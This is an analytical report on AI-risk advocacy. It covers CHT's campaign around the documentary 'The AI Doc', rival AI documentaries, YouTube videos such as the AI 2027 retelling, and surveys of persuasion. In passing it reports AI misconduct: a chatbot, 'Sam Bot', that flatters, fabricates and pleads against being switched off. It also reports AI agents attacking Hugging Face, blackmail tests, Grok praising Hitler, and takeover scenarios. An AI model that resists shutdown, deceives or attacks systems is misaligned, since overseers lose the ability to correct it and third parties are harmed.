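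One of the more definite requests concerns how people spend their money. Harris praises people who cancelled their OpenAI subscriptions in protest at its deal with the Department of Defense, and says that downloads of Anthropic's product surged. A boycott can punish a company for a particular decision, but this one moved customers from one competitor to another and did nothing to slow the AI race, which CHT considers the main source of the danger.

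Raskin called voting in the November 2026 midterm elections one of the most important things people could do. He asked Americans to research their candidates and demand that they take a stand, suggesting the questions "Are you pro human? Are you pro machine?" No candidate will claim to be pro machine, so the answers can't help anyone choose. A specific question such as "Will you vote for the AI LEAD Act?" would help. American charities like CHT can't endorse candidates, which may partly explain the vagueness, but they can ask candidates identical questions and publish the answers, provided they don't favour anyone.

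### The campaign page from March to September

In March 2026, one version of CHT's page was headed "From Movie to Movement". There, CHT recommended the Roadmap, listed the seven principles and invited people to follow its work, but didn't offer a movement to join. Another version from around the same time had the invitation "Join the Journey". By September, CHT was asking visitors to the page to join the Human Movement, which it called a way for ordinary people to get "a seat at the table". CHT seems to have prepared several designs at once, so these differences don't necessarily show a change of plan.

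The wording of the seven principles didn't change. By September, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was the best opportunity yet to make a specific demand about testing or containment, but the page that month didn't include one. A visitor who went there because of the attack would have found the advice written for March. A campaign page doesn't have to follow the news, and CHT's staff made their case elsewhere. Harris and Roher were still giving interviews about the film to Democracy Now! in October.

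When the film reached Netflix on 15 September, CHT asked supporters to watch it, share it with five people and host a screening. Sharing could in theory make the audience grow by itself. Suppose that one viewer in ten does as CHT asks, and one in five of the people they tell watches the film:

**new viewers per viewer = 0.1 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.1**

A thousand viewers would bring in 100 more, who would bring in another 10, and the total would stop at about 1,111. For the audience to keep growing, each viewer would have to bring in at least one other, which would mean sharing the film with five people at the same rate of persuasion. These rates are invented, but even generous ones usually give only a useful boost.

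CHT has also published *Preserving What Makes Us Human*, a report by a working group of experts in law, technology and philosophy, which offers "five core mandates" for the age of AI. These may be good mandates, but supporters who have just learned seven principles now have five more things to remember.

### What a broad alliance gains and gives up

On its page, CHT lists groups with which it is "in alliance", including Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, the Foresight Institute and Denizen. The Center for AI Safety is best known for warning of extinction from AI. The Foresight Institute was founded to promote advanced technologies such as nanotechnology and still supports their development. Denizen is a podcast and community concerned with changing economic and political systems. CHT also works with parents, including Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, and hopes to reach teachers and church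 groups.

These allies reach people who would never listen to CHT alone. A senator can dismiss a researcher who predicts extinction as a doomer, but less easily when the researcher arrives with a bereaved mother. Having such varied allies also suits Kwan's aim of keeping AI from dividing the left from the right. The film sought to be a "nonpartisan call to action", according to WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026).

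The campaign's allies have to agree on its text, so the wording is broad. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence can support "AI should have internationally agreed-upon limits", and so can someone who only wants governments to agree on labels for fake videos. This works while the campaign is raising awareness, but it becomes a problem when a legislator offers a compromise, because the allies may disagree about whether to accept it.

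In 2025 the technology industry pushed Congress to block states from regulating AI, and Carlton says companies justified this by complaining about a "patchwork" of state laws. If Congress offered strict rules for children's chatbots in return for overriding California's law on frontier models, a child-safety group might accept gladly, while a group worried about extinction would lose the law it cares about most. Both groups could cite the seven principles, so the alliance would have to work out its priorities during the negotiation.

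The Future of Life Institute, which according to Techdirt gave CHT money to help unify the message on existential risk, has built a broader alliance. In March 2026, three weeks before the film opened, it announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* lists signatories including the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several faith groups. The declaration's 34 principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

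*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, says the declaration defines the goals of "the emerging pro-human movement". Harris also uses the phrase "pro human" constantly. The shared phrase doesn't prove that the two campaigns coordinated, since both may have found that it tests well. But people who join the institute's pro-human mailing list may mistakenly think they have joined CHT's Human Movement.

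### One demand or many

Shapira, a sympathetic interviewer, made the strongest challenge to CHT's approach. He told Harris and Tremper that many people hear a discussion about AI risk, decide they are on the same team, and walk away thinking it's a crazy world. "And it kind of dissipates," he said. He wants an "off-button policy" that would let governments halt dangerous AI while they still can, and he asked Harris whether he would support one.

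Harris answered "For sure", then asked what it would look like in practice. Shapira replied that there are still "choke points", presumably things like the few factories that make the most advanced chips. Harris also said that, since AI models can now hack into computer systems, pausing is "getting into the realm of legitimacy" and shouldn't seem extreme. The campaign doesn't go as far as Harris, its most famous spokesman, since its seven principles don't include a pause or a ban.

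Shapira's worry fits what happened after *The Age of Stupid*, whose viewers soon lost their new motivation. That doesn't show whether a single demand works better than a long list, but a campaign that has viewers' attention for only a few months needs demands they can understand quickly.

Harris explained his reasons for a longer list in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026). He says that there are many different risks and that people shut down when they feel overwhelmed. His remedy is to see each risk clearly, from misuse to unemployment to surveillance, and then ask what to steer towards. Carlton similarly says on CHT's podcast that no single solution will ever be enough.

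She is right, but that doesn't mean every viewer needs every solution. A campaign can have seven principles and still ask for one thing at a time, such as a call about Grassley's whistleblower bill this month and one about the liability bill next month. That would address most of Shapira's objection without CHT abandoning any allies. A long list can also make viewers feel overwhelmed, which Harris wants to prevent.

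Tremper says his father "actually fully got it" when they watched the film together. That is an encouraging sign that the film can explain AI, but it doesn't answer Shapira's objection either, because Shapira was asking what happens to people like Tremper's father a month later.

Harris's question was fair, because an off button isn't yet a specific demand. Somebody would have to decide who can press it, what stops when they do, and how one country would know that another had stopped. In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for work on those problems in an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,224 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

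In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz explains how the letter's wording attracted so many people. The letter asks governments to prepare to slow AI down, not to do it now. It uses "pace", which sounds milder than "pause", and doesn't spell out the threat to human survival. Because the request is so narrow, people who disagree sharply about the size of the risk can sign together, since they all want the option to slow down.

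The letter's supporters had to accept a different drawback, since nothing slows down if governments grant the request. The signatories knew the subject well, but a request for governance tools would probably not interest a cinema audience.

A blunter demand can also attract a broad alliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bannon and Bengio, who agree on little else, both signed. So wanting a broad alliance doesn't by itself explain why CHT doesn't ask its supporters to call for a ban, though it may have other good reasons, such as the views of allies who want AI developed quickly.

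### Other groups that used the film

CHT doesn't control how others use the film, and groups with firmer demands have used it too. MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, put a banner reading "Check out The AI Doc, now streaming" on its website. The banner appears above fundraising updates from January and September 2016, so it probably runs across the whole site. Few newcomers read ten-year-old fundraising updates, so on these pages the banner mostly sends people to the film who are already worried about AI.

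MIRI has answered questions raised by the film for viewers who search for more information afterwards. In its answers, MIRI makes the one request that CHT leaves out, for a treaty to stop companies from building superintelligence. This is a cheap way for a small organisation to reach a new audience, because somebody else has paid for the film and the publicity. But it only reaches people curious enough to search, and many of them will already have heard of MIRI.

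Shapira used the film in a similar way. By interviewing Harris and Tremper on his programme, Doom Debates, he could present his argument for an off button to their audience while sending his own listeners to the film's website. If the two audiences already mostly overlap, the exchange adds very few people to the movement as a whole, even when everyone's mailing list grows.

*The AI Doc*'s most useful effect on advocacy may be leading viewers to join other groups' campaigns, but this is also one of its hardest effects to count. If a viewer ignored CHT and joined MIRI's campaign for a treaty six weeks after seeing the film, CHT's records would count that viewer as a failure, and MIRI might not know that the film had anything to do with it.

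### What the campaign has achieved so far

CHT's page includes the line "Millions of voices are a mandate" but doesn't give the number of people who have joined. There seem to be no public totals for members of the Human Movement, letters to legislators or screenings hosted with the campaign's help. CHT evidently considered publishing some figures, because an unfinished draft of its film page has a block headed "The Film in Numbers", with placeholder zeros and the label "Impressive statistic".

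The campaign funnel in the table gives an idea of what to expect from the cinema release. It starts with an estimated 106,000 tickets and applies a pessimistic and an optimistic set of rates, all of which are guesses.

| Step | Low rates | High rates |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 106,000 | 106,000 |
| Visit a campaign website | 1%, or 1,060 | 20%, or 21,200 |
| Sign up | 10% of visitors, or 106 | 40% of visitors, or 8,480 |
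| Still active after six months | 10% of sign-ups, or about 11 | 25% of sign-ups, or 2,120 |

The high estimate is 200 times the low one, so the calculation can't show whether the campaign succeeded, but it does put a rough upper limit on what the cinemas could have contributed. The high rates are very generous, since they assume that a fifth of the audience visited a website and that a tenth of those visitors were still active half a year later. Some of these people will also have been campaigning already.

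Harris wants politicians to feel that their phones never stop ringing. Spread evenly across the 435 House districts, 2,120 active people would come to about five per district, which an office can easily handle. Netflix viewers could change that. If 500,000 people watched there and behaved the same way, they would add between 50 and 10,000 active participants, or up to 23 more per district. Viewers can easily scan a code at home, but they can also turn the film off before it appears.

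The same 2,120 people would have much more influence if they were concentrated in one place. The *Chasing Ice* campaign focused on a single congressman for this reason. CHT could do something similar by sorting its members by district and asking those whose legislator is undecided to call about one bill. It may already do this privately, but on its public page it asks everyone to do the same thing.

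AI did become an issue in the midterms, as Harris and Raskin had hoped. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* reports an estimate that it came up in 40% of congressional races. Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* reports that the group Tomorrow Together spent $6.5 million supporting candidates who wanted more regulation. The Future of Life Institute had launched an $8 million advertising campaign in five states in March, according to TAG24. Neither Bolden nor Riccardi mentions *The AI Doc*.

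The film may have helped make voters receptive, but the other explanations are stronger. The institute's advertising budget alone was more than six times what the film took in its first two weeks in cinemas, and the July attack on Hugging Face gave every candidate a reason to talk about AI. There is also no good evidence yet that the campaign influenced a law. Most of the laws and bills CHT cites were in progress before the film opened.

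The election also tested the hope that AI could stay out of party politics. The Democratic analyst David Shor said afterwards that voters of both parties want regulation. Some prominent Republicans, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, have distanced themselves from President Trump's opposition to it. But Riccardi reports that many Democratic leaders now see AI as a way to beat Republicans. "I'd rather be us than them," said Karthik Ganapathy, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together. If AI regulation becomes a Democratic cause, CHT will find it harder to keep conservatives in its alliance.

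## Other AI documentaries and online videos, 2025 and 2026

Three other feature documentaries about AI came out in 2026, none with as large a campaign as *The AI Doc*. Their directors disagree with Roher, and with one another, about what the danger is. By then, far more people had watched a free YouTube video about AI risk than would see Roher's film in cinemas.

### The industry's family tree

Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* premiered at Sundance on 26 January 2026, the day before *The AI Doc*. Veatch traces the danger of AI to the history and beliefs of the people who built the industry. She opens with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users got to post Nazi messages within a day of its release in 2016, and then goes back to Francis Galton, the Victorian founder of eugenics, who wanted to improve the human population through selective breeding.

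The film links Galton to the present through statistics and Silicon Valley. According to Adams (2026), *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*, one of the film's experts explains that machine learning still uses methods that Karl Pearson and other statisticians developed out of eugenics. In an old television interview, William Shockley, who brought silicon to Silicon Valley, proposes a "voluntary sterilization bonus plan". The computer scientist John McCarthy says he and his colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" to explain their work to potential funders. Veatch thinks the term is still mainly marketing. In *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in ‘Ghost in the Machine’*, she told anlen and Cizek that the claim that a computer can think and will replace humanity "is a lie".

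Much of this history is well documented, but a method's origins don't determine what it does now. Medical researchers routinely use Pearson's correlation coefficient without ranking people by race. To connect eugenics with a chatbot, Veatch needs to show how the prejudice is passed on, and the most plausible route is through data. The Film Stage's *Sundance Review* (2026) quotes Dan McQuillan, one of her experts: "You tell it to find a pattern, and it will find a pattern." A system that learns from pictures that sexualise women will produce more of them, whether or not its makers know about Galton.

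Veatch saw this when she joined a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator. She asked for women standing in a coffee shop, and with each new version they wore fewer clothes. This is one user's experience, but it is better evidence about AI than Shockley's statements on television. Researchers could repeat the test with thousands of prompts, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with faces.

Her view of superintelligence as a sales pitch has a similar weakness, because a word people use to raise money can also describe something real. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face six months after the premiere, and they caused damage whether or not anyone calls what they did thinking. The attack makes it harder to treat the systems' abilities as mostly advertising, though it doesn't show that superintelligence is coming.

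Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* (PBS, 2026) lists 38 speakers, mostly academics and writers, along with several people in Kenya who prepare data for AI companies. Musk and Altman appear only in archive footage. Emily Bender, who appears in both this film and Roher's *The AI Doc*, prefers Veatch's. Timnit Gebru rejected *The AI Doc* on LinkedIn, and *‘What’s happening is horrifying’* (O'Sullivan, 2026) quotes her as writing, "They used us like chocolate chips." Veatch gives these critics more time than Roher did, but doesn't give anyone a chance to answer them.

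She also illustrates the film with AI-generated pictures, such as a dancing jug of Kool-Aid. She had expected everyone to recognise them, but her friends and family couldn't, so she put an "AI" or "NOT AI" label in the corner of the screen throughout the film. TheWrap's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ Review* (2026) finds the pictures inconsistent with a film that endorses rejecting AI. The labels at least let viewers test whether they can recognise AI-generated pictures themselves.

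### Making the film without a studio

Veatch says the usual funders didn't want a film critical of technology. She did the interviews over Zoom and edited them at night for a year. Her father and aunt invested, and a grant paid for the archive footage. The credits also name the Ford Foundation's documentary fund. She estimates that meeting the style guidelines of Netflix, HBO or Showtime costs at least $1 million, and she thinks films that get that much money conclude that technology companies should carry on.

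The cost is a real barrier for a film like hers. Her suggestion to O'Sullivan that better-funded rivals are "in the pocket of Big Tech" is much less convincing. AI executives gave Roher interviews, but that does not mean they paid for his film, and Netflix showed *The Social Dilemma* to tens of millions of households even though it attacks some of the richest companies in the world.

*Ghost in the Machine* opened in British cinemas in June and premiered on American television on 14 September, the day before *The AI Doc* reached Netflix. *Ghost in the Machine* is also free on PBS's YouTube channel. Visitors to the film's website can register to host a screening, join a book club or sign up for a newsletter.

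Partner groups had been showing the film since the spring. UCLA Law's announcement, *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), advertises a campus screening with a panel of scholars, and Amnesty International presented a screening at Bertha DocHouse, a London cinema. At least six of the seven experts Amnesty invited to join Veatch on stage also speak in the film, so the audience was unlikely to hear the kind of disagreement that followed the Dartmouth screening of *The AI Doc*.

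In June, Veatch told O'Sullivan that data centres would be the theme of the film's summer campaign in the United States. The subject suits local campaigning, as fracking did, and CHT's principles don't cover it. The campaign could also try to influence a live decision in New York, where the legislature passed a one-year moratorium on huge data centres that month, according to Hell Gate's *A New AI Documentary Wonders*. But Veatch had no comparable network in Britain, where she lives. "I don't know anyone here," she said.

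### The founders' second thoughts

Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 6 June 2026. The film is about scientists who made something they may not be able to control, and rivals too ambitious to slow down. Holt presents the history of AI as a child's development, from playing Atari games to controlling robots. In Variety's *Nick Holt on Tribeca Doc 'AI'*, he compares AI to a new species. Viewers learn at the end of the film that a chatbot suggested the title when Holt asked for a catchy one.

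Holt's main witness is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and now warns about them. Demis Hassabis, engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who works on the personality of Anthropic's Claude, also speak. Musk and Altman appear in old clips, though Holt tried to interview Altman. Veatch says Bender gave an interview that Holt didn't use. According to TheWrap's *‘AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About’ Review* (2026), Holt spends almost no time on AI's benefits, so viewers hear little from the optimists, who get a third of Roher's argument.

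Hinton asks how many examples there are of "more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things". His question is more useful than Leahy's comparison with ants because it doesn't assume that the machine has already escaped control. Hinton has elsewhere given one example, a mother whose baby gets her to do what it needs. Evolution made her care about the baby, but researchers disagree about whether engineers can make a machine care about people. The shortage of examples is a reason for concern, but it isn't a basis for estimating how likely people are to lose control of AI, because no animal designed the species that came to dominate it.

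When Holt asks whether everybody is doomed, Hinton replies that he doesn't know. He says that when he feels slightly depressed he thinks "people are toast," and when he is cheerful he thinks "We'll figure out a way." TheWrap ends its review with the gloomy remark, while Hell Gate quotes both. Readers who saw only the gloomy remark could easily mistake his description of his moods for a forecast.

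Near the end, Holt spends a long time with Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, who settled her lawsuit against Character.AI in January 2026. Holt argues that the safeguards Character.AI has since added show that the product was dangerous without them, but this is weak evidence because a company may add safeguards in response to a lawsuit. American courts generally don't accept later changes as proof that a product was defective, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make improvements.

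Sewell's death is a societal harm. It supports Holt's claim that companies released products too quickly, but it doesn't show that AI will become humanity's master, because a chatbot can hurt a vulnerable boy without having plans of its own. New York Theater's *AI* (2026) found the film too arty to be a clear guide to its subject. The film probably made itself less clear by moving from Hinton's new species to Sewell's death without separating the two risks.

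According to TechRadar's *How to watch AI* (2026), Channel 4 scheduled the film for 12 November 2026, with free streaming in the UK afterwards, and it had no American release by then. It doesn't appear to have its own petition or partner group. Its viewers are in roughly the same position as those of *Do You Trust This Computer?* in 2018, except that by 2026 they could easily find organisations and proposed laws to support. British broadcasting rules on political impartiality may have discouraged Channel 4 from recommending any.

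### Interviewing an imitation

Adam Bhala Lough spent months writing and phoning to request an interview with Sam Altman, without success. For *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, he instead hired an engineer in India to build "Sam Bot", a chatbot with Altman's face and voice. The film premiered at the South by Southwest festival and reached a few American cinemas in January 2026.

Lough got the idea of copying Altman from OpenAI, which had released a voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson after she refused to let it use hers. He told Liedtke (2026), in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk*, that this made him feel legally entitled to do the same to Altman. OpenAI denied imitating Johansson, and even if it did imitate her, that wouldn't entitle Lough to copy Altman, so satire would be a better defence.

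Sam Bot flatters Lough, makes things up and objects when he proposes to switch it off. Small (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Ignored His Interview Requests, So This Filmmaker Created a Deepfake* that the bot nearly took over as director, until lawyers explained that nobody can copyright a work created by AI. In the film's most unsettling scene, the bot asks to be kept running "for the sake of the greater good".

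Liedtke treats this as a demonstration of AI's tendency towards self-preservation. But Lough had commissioned a character based on a man who talks constantly about AI's benefits to humanity, and such a character would plead in those terms. Lough also filmed one bot and chose what to show, whereas Anthropic's researchers at least ran their blackmail tests many times and reported how often each model misbehaved.

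The scene is more useful as a lesson about persuasion. Viewers may feel sorry for Sam Bot even when they know it is a copy, and that is worth learning before a company's chatbot makes a similar appeal. Lough says the best way to deal with anxiety about AI is to talk about it, and he doesn't seem to ask viewers to do anything else.

### Eleven cents an hour

80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that focuses on AI risk, started a YouTube channel called AI in Context in 2025. Its first long video retells *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues. In it, AI systems speed up AI research until superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. In one ending the superintelligence kills everyone, and in the other people slow down in time.

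80,000 Hours reports that the video had 8.9 million views by December 2025, and that the organisation had expected between 15,000 and 50,000. The channel's next long video was about Grok, xAI's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler in July 2025.

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | About $50,000 | About $64,000 |
| Total cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
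| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |

The $0.39 figure is slightly too low, since $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is about $0.42. The accounting is otherwise fairly strict, because it includes staff time that a less careful organisation would have left out. For the AI 2027 video, that was about 450 hours, valued at roughly $110,000, or $244 an hour.

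The AI 2027 video was probably a lucky hit, and 80,000 Hours calls it "very special". The team credits its presenter, Aric Floyd, and its cinematic look. It also credits the topic, because a BBC World Service video about the same scenario was unusually successful too. The two AI in Context videos together cost about 18 cents per hour watched. That figure is a safer guide than 11 cents to the cost of another video, though two videos are very few to average.

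An hour of viewing may also be worth very little. 80,000 Hours compares it with an hour somebody spends reading its website, and guesses that it is worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much. Viewers are less likely to have found the organisation otherwise, which counts in the video's favour, but they are also less likely to be the people it wants to reach, and they may be half listening. The adjusted cost is:

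**cost per equivalent reading hour = cost per hour watched ÷ relative value of an hour watched**

For the AI 2027 video, this gives a cost of $0.33 if an hour of viewing is worth a third of an hour of reading, and $33 if it is worth 1/300 of an hour. 80,000 Hours says that even the higher cost compares well with other programmes it considers worthwhile. But the hundredfold range is a guess, and the low cost per hour of viewing doesn't narrow it.

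Nobody knows much about what viewers did after watching. About one subscription for every 45 views is a good result for a YouTube channel, but subscribing mainly means agreeing to see more videos. The AI 2027 video has more than 360,000 likes and 35,000 comments, including complaints about speculation and fear-mongering. 80,000 Hours admits it lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos change anyone's behaviour. It wants viewers to act on what they learn but isn't sure what to ask them to do.

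### A message in under a minute

In 2025, ControlAI, a London-based non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, offered a tool for writing to legislators on its *Take Action* page. For Americans, the tool generated a message and ControlAI sent it to their senators. For people in Britain, it generated an email asking their MP to sign ControlAI's campaign statement, a process that ControlAI said took less than a minute. Everyone else could copy a template.

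The American version is the easiest to evaluate because ControlAI sends the messages and can count them. When ControlAI only provides a template, it can't tell whether anyone wrote to a legislator unless they report back.

Making it so quick to contact a legislator should increase the number of messages, but it may reduce the effect of each one, since a legislator's staff can answer a thousand identical emails with one standard letter. ControlAI's *Ways to take action* advises supporters to explain their own concerns, refer to upcoming votes and follow up politely, but few people will do all that in a minute. The tool could still be a good start if ControlAI later persuades some of its users to phone or visit.

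ControlAI's guide also tells supporters to seek coverage by contacting film-makers and online creators who have shown an interest in AI. This doesn't establish that any video maker has promoted the contact tool, or how many messages their viewers sent. ControlAI could find out by giving each channel its own link to the tool and counting the messages sent through it.

### Cinema or YouTube

| | Cinema documentary | Online video |
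|---|---|---|
| Cost | At least $1 million to meet a big streaming service's guidelines, by Veatch's estimate | About $160,000 for the AI 2027 video |
| Reach | About 106,000 tickets for *The AI Doc* | 8.9 million views for the AI 2027 video |
| Time to make | Almost three years for *The AI Doc*, 21 months for Holt's film | 9 to 11 weeks for AI in Context |
| Control of the message | Directors share it with funders, distributors and the hosts of screenings | The channel controls the script and title, but YouTube decides whom to recommend it to |
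| Tracking viewers | Ticket sales and scans of a QR code | Viewing time, clicks and subscriptions |

The AI 2027 video had about 84 times as many views as *The AI Doc* sold tickets, but the average view lasted less than ten minutes. If every ticket buyer stayed for all 104 minutes, the cinema audience watched for about 184,000 hours, and the video's total was less than eight times that. Cinema-goers are also more likely to pay attention, since they have set aside an evening and can't easily open another tab.

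The cost comparison depends on what happens after the cinema release. Roher's budget isn't public, but if it was $1 million, those 184,000 hours of viewing would have cost about $5.40 each, nearly 50 times as much as an hour of viewing for the video. If Netflix added half a million complete viewings, the cost would fall to about 95 cents an hour. Ticket and streaming sales also recover some of a film's cost, and a campaign group that joins somebody else's film may pay none of it, whereas 80,000 Hours paid for its videos itself.

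Online videos can respond to events faster than documentaries can. Holt began work in September 2024. He says everyone was talking about superintelligence then, and that people took it for granted by the premiere. AI in Context could respond to Grok's outburst within months. But online videos also go out of date. Millions of people have watched a story with 2027 in its title, and if that year passes without superintelligence, a later video with better forecasts may not reach the same viewers.

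A YouTube channel can also keep improving a video's title and thumbnail after release. 80,000 Hours tests different versions on viewers and considers this crucial to its success. But the title that attracts the most clicks may promise more than the evidence supports, and the channel will see the clicks long before it learns what viewers came to believe.

YouTube's main advantage for a campaign is the link below the video. If one in every thousand views of the AI 2027 video had led to a message to a legislator, the video would have produced 8,900 messages at about $18 each. At one in ten thousand, it would have produced 890 messages at about $180 each. Both rates are invented, but a channel that linked to a tool like ControlAI's could measure the real rate in a week. It would still have to subtract messages from people who would have written anyway, and many of its viewers would live in countries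 where the tool offers only a template.

Filmmakers also have less need to choose between cinema and YouTube than they once did. Veatch took her film to Sundance, British cinemas and American public television, and it is now free on YouTube, like the AI 2027 video. A link beside the film could direct viewers in a town with a proposed data centre to the next planning meeting.

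## What has been measured about persuasion on AI risk

There is no known survey or trial of *The AI Doc*'s viewers. Apart from reviews and ratings, the evidence that the film changes minds is anecdotal, such as Tremper's story about his father. The closest substitute for a study of the film is a survey of people who attended a talk about extinction from AI at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, 16 days before the film opened. Other researchers have tested articles, headlines and short videos, mostly on paid participants.

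### An evening at Harvard

The speaker was Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He summarised the book's argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, objecting, for example, that chatbots learn from human writing and so may be good at understanding what people want. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

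Kestin and Soares ran an anonymous poll at the start and end of the evening (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). They asked people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies does much to stop them. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and rated their confidence in the answer. They were also asked for their occupation and whether they agreed with the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the second poll, Kestin and Soares repeated these questions and asked how much people had already known about the subject.

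About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered the first poll and 113 answered the second. Kestin and Soares could match the responses of 89 people who answered both.

| Answers from the 89 matched participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Put the risk at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
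| Agree that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

Kestin and Soares emphasize the rise in the median, which they report as 50% to 70%, using the midpoints of the two ranges. This makes the evening look more persuasive than it was, because the median could only move in whole ranges, and those in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide. The mean rose by 6.4 points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

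Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down. Kestin and Soares tested this with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls by more than chance would produce. The result was highly significant (p < 0.001). They also calculated how much better the data fit a world in which 29 out of 35 changes go up than one in which each change is a coin toss:

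**likelihood ratio = (29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 ÷ (1/2)^35 ≈ 3,734**

This ratio can never favour the coin toss, because the rival hypothesis is always the one that fits the data best. But that bias is far too small to explain a ratio of 3,734. The shift was almost certainly not due to chance, although neither calculation can show what caused it.

Newcomers moved most:

| Said they already knew | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
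|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining participant had known nothing. Familiarity and change had a moderate, statistically significant correlation of −0.38. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections Kestin raised, but only two experts changed their answer, so there may be no real effect to explain.

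The pattern among everyone else is plausible, and it matches Howell's finding that *The Age of Stupid* had the most effect on people who had been doing little. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only at the end of the evening, when people surprised by the talk might well have decided they had known only a little beforehand. Being persuaded could therefore have caused some of the low familiarity ratings, rather than low familiarity making people easier to persuade.

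### Who came, and who stayed to the end

The two polls were only about an hour apart, so outside news is very unlikely to explain the change. But there was no control group, and people who answer the same question twice don't always give the same answer. Polling an audience before and after an unrelated lecture would have shown how much answers drift without any argument about AI. A control group would not have removed the pressure to agree with a speaker who was still in the room, although the poll's anonymity helps a little. The speaker and the moderator also designed the poll and wrote up the results, but they are candid about most of its limits.

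Forty people answered only the first poll. If none of them had changed their minds, the mean shift among everyone who took that poll would drop from 6.4 points to 4.4. It would be lower still if some of them left because the talk annoyed them.

The choice to attend had a bigger effect. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched participants agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority. The figure was 70% in a national poll of voters in July 2023 and about 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have moved since then, but probably not enough to explain a 53-point gap within one university. However, only four of the 89 participants were undergraduates.

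*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. At Harvard, familiarity made no significant difference to people's initial estimates. The results may differ because the two groups do, but also because people who know little about the subject and aren't worried about it are unlikely to spend an evening hearing about it.

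The survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument can raise the estimates of people who are already interested, at least immediately afterward. Nobody asked the audience again a week later, so we don't know whether the increase lasted. The survey also can't show how the same hour would affect people who didn't attend. They might be harder to persuade because the subject bores them, or easier because the arguments would be new.

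### Short videos and written arguments

An earlier study dealt with self-selection by paying people to take part. *Paper summary* describes research by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about such risks. She showed ten news articles and videos about AI to American and Dutch adults, with 50 people for each item. On average, their estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did, though the videos and articles also differed in content.

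Georgiadis also asked people to list the most likely causes of extinction. She counted an item as effective for a person who ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. By this measure, the items were effective for between 26% and 64% of people, with an average of 40%. This count leaves out anyone who ranked AI lower or stopped mentioning it. If people's rankings vary at random, some will rise anyway, and those rises would be counted as effects of the item.

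In 2024, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or take away much of humanity's power, read one short argument, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Counting only the increases would overstate the arguments' effect, because nearly as many people lowered their estimates and the average increase was only about 1.3 points.

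| | Harvard audience | American and Dutch participants | Grace's American participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they saw or read | A live talk and discussion of about an hour | One article or video | One short written argument |
| Mean estimate at the start | 50.5% | 13.5% | 24% |
| Mean change | +6.4 points | +6.8 points | About +1.3 points |
| Comparison group | None | None | People who read a dummy argument |

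The three studies used different questions, so the changes aren't strictly comparable, but the studies without a comparison group report changes about five times as large.

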